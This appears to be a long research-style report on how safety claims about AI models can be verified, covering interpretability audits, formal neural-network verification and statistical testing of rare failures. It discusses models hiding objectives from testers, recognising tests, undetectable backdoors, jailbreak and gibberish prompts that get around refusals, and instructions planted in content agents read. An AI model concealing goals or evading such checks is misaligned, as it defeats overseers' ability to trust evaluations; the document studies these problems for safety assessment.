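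The same problem affects any incomplete decomposition. Write the model's activity as

h = ĥ + e

where ĥ is the part the features explain and e is what they leave out. The model's later layers work on h, not on ĥ. Suppose that some later step depends on the dot product of h with a direction w, which stands for a dangerous plan. Then

w · h = w · ĥ + w · e

and an examiner who reports that w · ĥ is zero has said nothing about w · e. If the features explain 65% of the variance, the typical length of e is √0.35, or about 59% of the length of h, when both are measured from their averages. There is plenty of room in it for a plan.

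Variance is a poor guide to importance, so a pass mark such as 99% of the variance would not justify treating the rest as noise. Gurnee and colleagues split their representations of concepts into the part that their lens could read and the remainder. The readable part had only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in only 5%. Here the small part happened to be the readable one, but the small part that a future tool leaves out may not be harmless.

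To infer absence from internal evidence, an examiner would need to know that:

- the features cover everything the model's later layers can use, including combinations that cancel as A, B and C do in the triangle
- every label is right, so that no "coffee" feature is doing something else
- the result holds for inputs the examiner has not tried

Nanda and colleagues came close to this for the adding network, where they could run every possible input. A language model has far too many possible inputs to run them all, so meeting the last condition requires something like a mathematical proof.

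Certifying a capability limit requires still more, because the limit also covers what elicitation could bring out of the model. A description of what the model is computing now does not show how close it is to being able to do something else.

A weaker claim is within reach, and it relies on measuring how often a method misses. An examiner can take copies of a model, have someone plant hidden objectives in them, and count how many the method finds. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that the method finds 95% of planted ones with a 1% false-alarm rate. After a clean result, the chance falls to

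(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.6%

If the method finds half of the planted objectives, the chance falls only to about 5%. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri et al., 2026), a set of models with hidden behaviours for testing audit techniques, is a step towards such figures.

The main weakness of testing with planted faults is that they may be easier to find than natural ones. Nanda suspects that training a model on a narrow fault disturbs its internals in a way that leaves the subject of the training active nearly all the time. If he is right, the miss rate measured on planted faults will be lower than the miss rate for natural ones.

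### Adding internal evidence to audits

Seth and Sankarapu (May 2026) argue that behavioural tests cannot verify that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same results as a model without one, however many tests are run. They think interpretability cannot yet verify this either. They want interpretability added to the voluntary access that some developers already give outside evaluators, and governments to stop writing rules as though good test results could rule out a hidden objective.

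They accept that behavioural tests are enough for some claims, including limits on bias and the presence of a capability. They are less clear about the absence of a capability. In their main thesis, they argue that behavioural tests cannot support claims of limits on catastrophic capabilities, but elsewhere they say such tests handle limits on narrow capabilities well. The two cases seem to differ mostly in severity. A worse outcome is a good reason to demand stronger evidence, but it does not change what a test can show.

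Their proposal is specific enough to try. A developer makes a claim of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", for example that it refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons, and supports it in three ways besides the usual refusal rates:

- a linear probe that recognises from the model's activity when a prompt calls for the behaviour, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 on examples the developer has not used
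- a patching result that identifies which components the refusals depend on, with an effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate
- a comparison with the model before safety training, showing that the mechanism appeared during that training

An outside verifier repeats all three on sealed hardware, which keeps the weights secret, and uses a fixed amount of computing, such as one day on a single H100 chip. The verifier publishes the outcome even if it is a failure.

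Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible in this setting for models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They call full patching on models with more than 405 billion weights aspirational, because sealed hardware cannot yet run models of that size at a reasonable cost. The analysis itself may be less of an obstacle than the hardware, since Nanda's team built a rough Jacobian lens for a model with 397 billion weights in about an hour on eight H200 chips, although those chips were not sealed.

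A bigger problem is that the trial would not test whether the model has hidden objectives, which is the question that motivates it. The three kinds of evidence all point to the presence of a mechanism that produces refusals. A model could provide all three and still have a hidden objective unrelated to biological weapons, or a second route to the same harmful answer that the refusal mechanism does not affect. The trial would still be worth running, because a refusal rate backed by a known mechanism is better evidence that the model reliably refuses than a refusal rate alone.

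People who think internal evidence is already useful can point to findings that behavioural tests missed. Besides the auditing game and the blackmail experiment, Seth and Sankarapu cite work by Yin and colleagues (2025) on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. A probe showed that the internal signal for refusing dropped sharply partway through the working, before the final answer gave any sign of it. That drop shows a developer where to look for the fault. A method that works half the time is well worth having for an auditor looking for problems, who can also check the results of several imperfect methods against one another.

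Critics object that finding problems in a model is different from certifying that it is safe. They worry that probes and circuit diagrams would make a weak claim look like a scientific explanation. Seth and Sankarapu call this the strongest objection to their proposal. They answer that three independent kinds of evidence are harder to fake than one, and that governments should ask for narrower claims if the trial fails. They also concede that a developer could train a model to have a neat, easily probed mechanism that accounts for little of its actual computation. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof about undetectable backdoors further strengthens the critics' case when the developer is dishonest.

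Experiments could partly settle the disagreement. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if, within two or three years, trials showed that probes, patching and before-and-after comparisons were no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones. They would also revise it substantially if evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

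## What can be proved about a neural network

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Formal verification is the use of such proofs to check software and hardware. For a neural network it usually comes down to one question: for every input in some set, does the output stay within some limit? With f for the network, X for the set of inputs and c for the limit, the claim is

f(x) ≤ c  for every x in X

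Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (2025), call the description of X the precondition and the limit on the output the postcondition. Together they make up the specification. Most verification tools search for an input in X whose output breaks the limit. If a tool finds one, the developer has a counterexample to fix. If it proves that no such input exists, the claim is true. The tool may also run out of time and leave the claim undecided.

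### A network with two neurons

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and a network that computes

y = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1)

Each term is one neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero. A person can see that y is the distance between x1 and x2, so its true maximum is 1. Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5.

The method of checking that takes the least computation goes through the network one step at a time, calculating the range of values each step can produce. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's output has the same range, so y lies between 0 and 2. The requirement is true, but this method cannot prove it because it treats the neurons separately and misses that they are never both positive. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that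 methods of this family can make "stupid mistakes" when they over-approximate badly, but that they work well in practice.

Splitting the problem into cases fixes the mistake:

- If x1 is at least x2, the second neuron outputs 0 and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1.
- If x1 is below x2, the first neuron outputs 0 and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1.

Both cases stay under 1.5, so the requirement holds for every input. This method is hard to scale because each neuron can be on or off, so k neurons can produce up to 2^k cases. For 300 neurons, that limit is about 2 × 10^90.

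Good tools put off splitting for as long as they can by carrying formulas through the network instead of ranges. Write z for x1 − x2. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (1 + z)/2, and max(0, −z) never rises above (1 − z)/2. Therefore

y ≤ (1 + z)/2 + (1 − z)/2 = 1

The z cancels, and the proof needs no cases. But the lines fit loosely in the middle. At z = 0 each gives 0.5 where the neuron outputs 0, and this slack builds up over many layers. When the final bound is too loose to settle the question, the tool uses a method called branch and bound. It splits the problem into two cases at one neuron, computes tighter bounds for each, and repeats, dropping any branch as soon as its bound is good enough.

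Dolcetti and colleagues distinguish complete methods, which settle every question given enough time, from incomplete ones, which rely on approximation alone. An incomplete method scales to larger networks. It may fail to verify a true claim, but it never verifies a false one unless its software has a bug.

### Why there is no fast method for every network

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published a verification tool called Reluplex, along with a proof that verifying networks of this kind is NP-complete. The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, every clause has a form such as "a or not b or c", and the solver must find true and false values that satisfy all the clauses at once. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron

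max(0, b − a − c)

outputs 1 if that clause fails and 0 if it holds. Two more neurons per variable can check that an input is exactly 0 or 1, since max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero only at those two values. Finding an input for which all these checks come to zero is the same as solving the puzzle. A tool that quickly verified every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no method can.

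This result concerns the worst case, and tools often do much better. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools in this annual contest gave correct answers for all 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each.

Katz and colleagues tested their tool on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each of the 45 networks has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Five inputs describe the situation, five outputs score the possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. A typical requirement is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition,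 each check had a limit of 116 seconds, and three tools settled all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

That is a success for formal verification, achieved under favourable conditions. The network's entire input is five numbers, engineers know what each one means, and they can state in advance which advice would be wrong.

### What verification tools could handle in 2026

Eight teams took part in the competition in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and eleven submitted tools in 2026. The networks in 2026 ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines line-shaped bounds with branch and bound, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%.

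| Networks | Weights | What the tool had to prove | α,β-CROWN's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice is acceptable over a range of situations | 139 proved, 47 refuted, of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a region gets the same label | 418 proved, 662 refuted, of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to an image do not change its label | 123 proved, of 200 |
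| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to an image do not change its label | 18 proved, of 18 |

The last row is less impressive than it looks because each of its 18 proofs concerns changes to just one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel. A certificate based on these proofs would cover only those 18 photographs and images that differ slightly from them.

The vision transformers matter more here because they use attention, as language models do. The benchmark uses versions shrunk to two or three layers to make verification feasible, with one standard component swapped for a simpler one. These networks label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Each question allows every pixel value to change by 1/255 of its full range, which a person would hardly notice. The benchmark also leaves out images that a basic method could easily verify, so 123 out of 200 understates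 how well α,β-CROWN would do on typical images.

ACT, a tool that came tenth in the main track, reported proofs for all 200 cases in the benchmark. That may be an advance, but the benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose faulty tools. A program that answered "proved" every time would have received full marks. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

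The sentence classifiers come closest to the language problems that worry regulators. One dataset concerns questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other concerns medical queries. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, the benchmark shortens the list to 30 numbers, and a small network sorts the shortened lists into two classes. The proposers built each region to verify by generating misspellings and paraphrases of a sentence and drawing the smallest box that contained all the resulting points. The tools examined only the small network. A proof does not cover a new paraphrase that the language model places outside the box. The requirement also failed for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, even though the proposers had trained the network to resist such changes.

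Training can make networks easier to verify but less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained for provable robustness. One labeled 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that its answer was stable under small changes for 66.0%. When the permitted changes were four times as large, a network of the same design labeled only about 57% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

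A language model with 100 billion weights is about 700 times the size of VGG-16 and more than a million times the size of the vision transformers. Faster chips and better bounds will close some of that gap. Defining what to prove is harder than dealing with size. A tool can describe "all images within 1/255 of this one" in a line, but nobody can describe "all requests for help with a nerve agent, in any wording" as a set of inputs, or write a formula that recognises a harmful answer. Dolcetti and colleagues likewise find that properties of generative models are harder to define than those of classifiers.

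### Rice's theorem and the number of possible prompts

People sometimes argue that Rice's theorem (1953) makes verifying an AI system impossible in principle. The theorem covers properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever prints a certain word. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

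If a checker could tell, for any program, whether it ever prints "launch", it could also be used to tell whether any program P eventually finishes. We could write a new program that runs P silently and then prints "launch", so that it prints the word only if P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it finishes, so no such checker can exist.

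Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but engineers can still prove things about a particular program. A trained model is fairly simple in one respect, because each pass through its layers always ends. If the developer limits the length of the prompt and the answer and switches off random sampling, there are finitely many possible prompts, each with exactly one answer, so in principle someone could run them all.

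Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) reach a compatible result by a different method in *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*. They prove that some classification and training problems have no general algorithmic solution when the inputs and weights can be any real numbers. These obstacles disappear when every value has a fixed number of decimal places, as in a computer. However, they warn that no algorithm can decide in general which rounded values faithfully represent the original ones.

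What is possible in principle can still be hopeless in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different prompts of exactly 100 tokens is

50,000^100 ≈ 10^470

Nanda and colleagues' adding network had only 12,769 possible inputs. A language model has far more, even if prompts are limited to 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. If a billion computers had each tested a billion of these prompts a second since the Big Bang, they would have tested fewer than 10^36 of them. Most of the prompts are gibberish, but an examiner cannot skip those, because attackers have found strings of gibberish that get around refusals.

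Rice's theorem becomes relevant again, to some extent, with agents. An agent with unlimited memory and time could write and run any program, so a general procedure for predicting everything it will do would have to predict what any program will do. Real agents have finite memory and developers can cap their steps, so the list of possibilities is finite, but it is far longer than for the network alone.

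### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

If checking every input takes too long, an explanation of how the network works may allow a shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 very small transformers, each with one attention layer and no MLP. They trained the transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, and the transformers gave the right answer for 99.92% of inputs on average.

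There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the network can feasibly be run on all of them. This gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. Gross and colleagues chose inputs of four numbers because that was the longest length at which they could still test every input.

Attention in these networks goes mostly to large numbers, and the rest of the network copies whatever receives attention. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. If the input is 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 gets 3.4/6.4 of the attention, or about 53%. If the input is 40, 30, 30, 30, the 40 gets practically all of it. The first input is much harder for the network, so a proof that handles it can also cover many easier inputs without running the network on each one. There are 265,761 inputs whose largest number is 40, and a proof of this kind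 can handle most of them in groups.

| How the proof works | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate the network's three pathways and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace two of the network's tables with simpler approximations | about 2 million | 61.0% |

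Going from the first row to the second cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. In later rows, the proven accuracy falls fast. The networks' true accuracy is the same in every row.

The bound loosens because the explanation is incomplete, and the researchers had to assume that whatever it left out would always do as much damage as possible. Suppose that ten leftover errors can each push a result up or down by 0.1. If they are independent, they mostly cancel, and their typical total is about 0.3. But a proof has to allow for all ten pushing in the same direction, for a total of 1.0. In a deeper network, errors from one layer feed into the next, and the worst case grows further. When the leftover errors were handled with a cruder method that took a similar amount of computation, the guarantee in the table's last row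 fell from 61% to 0.0003%.

Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of unexplained error as a key obstacle to applying the method elsewhere, and it looks severe for language models. The toy networks have one layer and a task anyone can describe in a sentence, while existing explanations of a language model can leave out a third of the variance in its activity. The guarantee is also an average over randomly chosen inputs, so a figure of 95.3% would allow failures on nearly one input in twenty without showing which ones. Such a guarantee could not support a claim that a model never does something.

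Compact proofs may be more useful for judging explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how a researcher can turn any causal explanation of a network into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A faithful explanation gives a tight bound with little computation, while a misleading one gives a bound close to zero. An auditor who receives a persuasive circuit diagram could ask for this bound, at least if the network is small enough for it to be computed.

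### Guaranteed safe AI

The proofs discussed so far concern only a network's numerical inputs and outputs, but harm happens outside the network. To prove that a robot will not injure anyone, an engineer also has to model the floor, the brakes and the people nearby.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of the most dangerous systems to do this. The group includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field. Their proposal has three components:

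- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can audit

Some researchers argue that testing alone cannot provide high confidence, because test inputs may differ from inputs in real use and a deceptive system might recognise a test. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare the state of AI to bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

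Suppose a warehouse robot must be able to stop within one metre. At speed v and a constant braking rate a, its stopping distance is v²/2a. If the world model assumes that the brakes slow the robot by at least 3 metres per second every second, an engineer can prove that a robot moving at 2 metres per second will always stop within 4/6, or about 0.67, of a metre. Then someone spills oil, and the braking rate drops to 1. The robot now needs 2 metres to stop, and it hits a worker. The proof was correct under its assumption about the braking rate, but the assumption did not hold on the oily floor.

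The main objection to the proposal is that a proof can be no more reliable than its world model and its specification, and nobody knows how to make those reliable for a general-purpose system. Even a system that meets its specification can cause harm. For example, a robot that is required to stop within a metre, and always does, may still knock over a shelf that lands on someone. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to formalise in general, although they cite theoretical attempts at both.

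They offer several replies. A world model can be made conservative by including more possibilities than will really occur. In the warehouse, assuming a braking rate of 1 everywhere would account for the oil and cut the robot's top speed to about 1.4 metres per second. Developers can also use many world models and specifications at once, with a probability for each, and can define harm separately for each setting. When a full proof is out of reach, they can settle for an upper bound on the probability of harm. Testing also depends on strong assumptions, so the need for assumptions counts against every approach.

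These replies work best where the surroundings are simple and an accident has a physical description. Caution slows the robot somewhat, and the factory may accept that. But someone still had to think of a slippery floor, and a set of world models gives little protection if they all leave out the same thing. For a chatbot, the world model would have to predict what readers do with an answer, including readers who need only one missing step of a dangerous recipe. Using a cautious version of that model would mean blocking nearly all chemistry. So the proposal seems plausible for a power grid or a vehicle and very far off for a general assistant.

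One benchmark in the verification competition is close to a miniature version of this. It concerns a controller for a simplified drone. Its designers trained a second function that assigns a number to every state of the drone, and the tools must prove properties showing that the drone will settle down. A small neural network, trained to imitate the drone's physics, serves as the world model. The whole problem has 275 weights and six inputs, and the two best tools answered all 80 questions, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The proofs are all about the imitation, and whether they hold for a drone depends on how closely the imitation matches its flight, which the tools cannot check.

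### A certificate with each result

A developer can also check each of the model's answers instead of proving properties of the model itself. Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia (2026) call this certifiable machine learning in *Certificates in AI*. The system must provide, with each result, a certificate that others can verify.

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Solving a 3-SAT problem with 100 variables may take a long search, but anyone can confirm a proposed solution by checking that it satisfies every clause. The check is the same whether the solution came from a careful algorithm, a neural network or a lucky guess.

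When a verification tool in the competition claims that a requirement is false, it has to supply an input that violates the requirement, and the organisers run the network on that input to check. A tool that claims the requirement is true supplies no evidence that can be checked this way, so people have to trust the tool, and tools have bugs. The tool that came fourth in the main track gave 94 answers that the organisers marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, over two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

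Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require proofs for true claims as well. For the two-neuron network, such a proof could be just the two lines, (1 + z)/2 and (1 − z)/2. Anyone can confirm that each lies above its neuron's output and that they add up to 1, without knowing how the tool found them.

This approach suits the methods that engineers already use to approve software. The checker can be a short, ordinary program, so they can trace each line to a requirement and test it in the usual way. Developers can retrain the model without certifying the checker again. If the model gets worse, the system rejects more of its answers, which is inconvenient but not dangerous as long as rejecting an answer is safe. During an aircraft landing, it would be safe only if another controller could take over.

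The checker needs a precise definition of a correct answer. Logic puzzles have one, and engineers can write one for a delivery schedule or a piece of code with a formal specification, but none exists for good medical advice or for a chemistry lesson that wouldn't help someone poison people. A certificate can also be correct when the definition leaves out a requirement. For example, if a program has to sort a list and the checker tests only whether the output is in order, an empty list passes.

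Cryptographers produce a different kind of certificate, called a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a model with particular weights produced a given output, without revealing the weights. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), a system called zkGPT can do this for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in under 25 seconds, with a proof of about 101 kilobytes. zkGPT does not yet cover long answers. An auditor could use such a proof to check that a company is running the version it had certified. The proof would be equally valid for a harmful answer, because it establishes only which model produced the answer.

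## How many tests a safety claim needs

When developers can't prove that a model is safe, they can still test a sample of inputs and use statistics to bound how often it fails on the rest. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 3,000 test prompts. Its failure rate might be zero, or just low enough that the test happened to miss every failure. A simple formula gives the highest failure rate still plausible after such a result.

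### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the model fails on a randomly chosen prompt. If the tests are independent, the chance that n of them show no failure is

(1 − p)^n

The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

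p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because they have seen no complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not one of 2%.

| Clean tests | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at a million requests |
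|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 30 million | one in ten million | one every ten days |

A model that passes 3,000 tests could therefore still give up to 1,000 harmful answers a day. To support a limit of one harmful answer in ten million, a developer needs 30 million tests without a failure, or about 47 million if one fails. A developer might be able to run that many short prompts, but a person or an automated system would have to judge every answer. For an agent whose tasks take an hour each, 30 million tests would take more than 3,400 years of running time.

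Other evidence can tighten the bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the test results with what is already known, and warns that cautious 95% bounds can distort later calculations. Suppose an auditor checks the same 3,000 answers for 100 kinds of harm and finds none. Each kind has a bound of 0.1%, so adding them up gives 10%. But since none of the answers contained any of the harms, the bound on all of them together is also 0.1%. For a language model, the natural source of prior knowledge is an earlier version, which is useful only if retraining has not changed the behaviour being tested.

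### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Aviation's target for a function such as flight control is at most one failure per billion hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one system or 342 years for a thousand copies running at once.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods could not feasibly establish such rates. They also examined two possible shortcuts. The first, reliability growth models, extrapolates from how failures become rarer as engineers fix bugs, but it still required too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write versions of the same program, so that one can still work when another fails. If two versions each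 fail once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But the teams may make mistakes in the same difficult places, and Butler and Finelli found that no experiment could justify assuming independence at such low rates.

When AI developers put a filter around a model, they can multiply the two failure rates only if the failures are independent. If the model gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000 and the filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000, independent failures would let through one harmful answer per million requests. But wording that makes the model fail may also make the filter fail, especially if both were trained on similar text, so the actual rate could be higher.

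Ashmore (2014) was less pessimistic in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argued that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he did not expect this to be practical in every case. He also argued that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Language model developers cannot trace a model's weights to requirements, so they have to rely more on tests than aircraft engineers do.

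### Three assumptions behind the rule

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, that they come from the same distribution as real use, and that testers recognise a failure when it happens. All three assumptions are doubtful for language models and even more doubtful for agents.

Tests aren't independent when they resemble one another. A tester might write 100 scenarios and have a model reword each one 30 times. If all the versions of a scenario tend to pass or fail together, the 3,000 prompts provide little more evidence than 100 tests, and the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.1%. The results also stop being independent if a developer fixes each failure and reruns the same prompts until they all pass. An agent's run of 3,000 steps may count as only one test, because misreading the instructions at the start can make every later step wrong. Several agents that share a memory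 can also fail together.

The second assumption fails because users do not send the prompts that testers expect. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a finding by Stanovsky and colleagues that minor changes in wording or format made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. Attackers also search for failures, trying variations of a prompt until one works. Once someone posts that prompt online, a failure that ordinary users would meet once in ten million requests can happen every time the prompt is used. Agents also read websites and files that may change after the test, and an attacker can plant instructions in them.

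Failures can also be hard to recognise. A wrong drug dose may look plausible to a grader who is not a doctor. If graders catch only a share s of failures, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(n × s)

so catching half of them doubles it. That correction requires knowing s, and graders who never catch a certain kind of failure learn nothing about its rate. With agents the damage may appear only later, for instance when someone exploits a security hole in code that an agent wrote months earlier.

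Even when all three assumptions hold, the bound does not support a claim that a model cannot do something, because random prompts can miss abilities that deliberate elicitation could reveal.

### The look-up table

A fixed set of tests can prove little by itself. A program that stores every question in a biology exam along with the right answer would get full marks, but it could not answer any other question, so its score does not measure knowledge of biology. Similarly, a program could store a harmless reply to every prompt in a safety test and send all other prompts to a model that will help with anything. It would pass the test but help with any harmful request that the test did not include.

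Neither program is realistic, although the adding network that Nanda and colleagues studied was close to the first early in training, when it had memorised its examples. Test results alone cannot distinguish these programs from ones that behave on new inputs as they did in the tests. An examiner needs some further reason to expect that a program will do so.

Stanovsky and colleagues explain that a car that withstands a crash test at 50 km/h should also withstand slower crashes, because they involve less force. They contrast this with a chatbot in a children's toy, which a regulator tests on three dangerous requests and three safe ones. Only the three dangerous requests happen to contain the word "help", so a model that refuses only requests with that word gets every answer right. The same model would still answer "provide instructions for building a bomb", because that request doesn't contain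 "help".

If testers draw fresh prompts at random from real use, the rule of three applies without any theory of how the model works. A look-up table would fail such a test, because there are far too many possible prompts to store. The toy would fail it too, as soon as a child asked for something dangerous without using the word "help". Stanovsky and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates how a model will behave in future. But testers do need a theory of how the model works when their claim extends to prompts unlike those in the sample, as most safety claims do.

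### Getting more from a smaller sample

Researchers have tried to support claims about rare failures with fewer tests. Their methods all add an assumption about how unobserved failures relate to the observed results.

#### Fitting a curve

Levy and Perl want to turn statistical testing into a certificate. They point out that no major regulatory framework states how low a failure rate has to be. Under their proposal, a regulator would first set the highest acceptable rate and the range of inputs it covers. The developer would then estimate the actual rate with an existing method called RoMA:

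1. Take an input that the network classifies correctly and make many slightly altered copies, for example by adding random noise.
2. Run the network on each copy and record its highest confidence in any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If they don't, apply a standard transformation and check again.
4. Use the curve to calculate how often the score would be high enough to cause a failure.

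An extension called gRoMA repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

The last step of RoMA can produce a very small failure probability from a modest sample. Suppose the scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a failure requires a score of 0.50, which is six standard deviations above the average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about one in a billion will be that high. If they follow a distribution with the same average and standard deviation but heavier tails (Student's t with five degrees of freedom), about one in 3,500 will be. A normality test can check the distribution only where there are data, and a sample of a few thousand scores will usually have none that far from the average.

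Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1% of exact results on small collision-avoidance networks in under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours. When researchers added random typing errors to a language model's input, the scores often failed the normality test. The estimates of how often the model withstood the errors were still close to the true values, at 94.44% against 94.61% and 93.94% against 93.84%. However, the model failed 5–6% of the time in these tests, and accuracy to a fraction of a percentage point doesn't show whether a method can tell one failure in a billion from one in a million.

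The margin of error is an obstacle too. Levy and Perl propose calculating it with Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and they note that developers can work out the necessary sample size in advance. They don't give a number for their example, a limit of one in a billion with 99% confidence. A margin that small requires

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

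samples, which would take about 73,000 years at a million tests a second. They acknowledge that the inequality is conservative. Their case study, a car's emergency braking system, sets out how certification would work but reports no measured failure rate. The method also covers only random disturbances, so a certificate would say nothing about deliberate attacks.

#### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

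*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each prompt by measuring the probability that the model complies, which it calls the prompt's elicitation probability. A model that samples its words may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once, and an ordinary test would probably record a refusal. The paper then tracks how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of tested prompts increases.

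In their model, −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts succeeds once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶) and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 10^−2.67, or about one in 460, for 10,000 prompts and 10^−1.78, or about one in 60, for 100,000. A prompt that works once in 60 attempts is a practical way to misuse a model, and the developer would have predicted that such a prompt exists without having found it.

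The researchers fitted this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in each test set. They tested it on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of a particular harmful answer or keyword, which takes less computation than generating and judging thousands of answers. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. When they predicted the single worst prompt, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% of all the worst-prompt forecasts were too low. The average error in the worst-prompt tests, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50.

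That is useful for a developer deciding what to fix before release, but too imprecise for a certificate with a strict limit. The forecasts also assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that the pattern among the ten worst prompts continues. An attacker who invents a new kind of prompt breaks the first assumption. Jones and colleagues suggest that using data from a beta test can partly address this, although users may change their habits later.

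#### Estimating rare outputs from inside the model

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a model would choose a particular token next when the true rate was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They used models with one, two and four layers, and ran each about 4.3 billion times on random inputs to find the true rates. They gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few to see most of these outputs even once.

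One approach is importance sampling, in which testers search for inputs that produce the rare output and then correct the estimate for having looked for them. Suppose one input in a million contains a certain phrase, and the phrase always causes a failure. A tester could include the phrase in half of the tests and give each failure a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5, or two in a million. Half of the tests would fail, so the average would be the correct rate of one in a million. But if the search misses every input that causes the failure, the estimate is zero.

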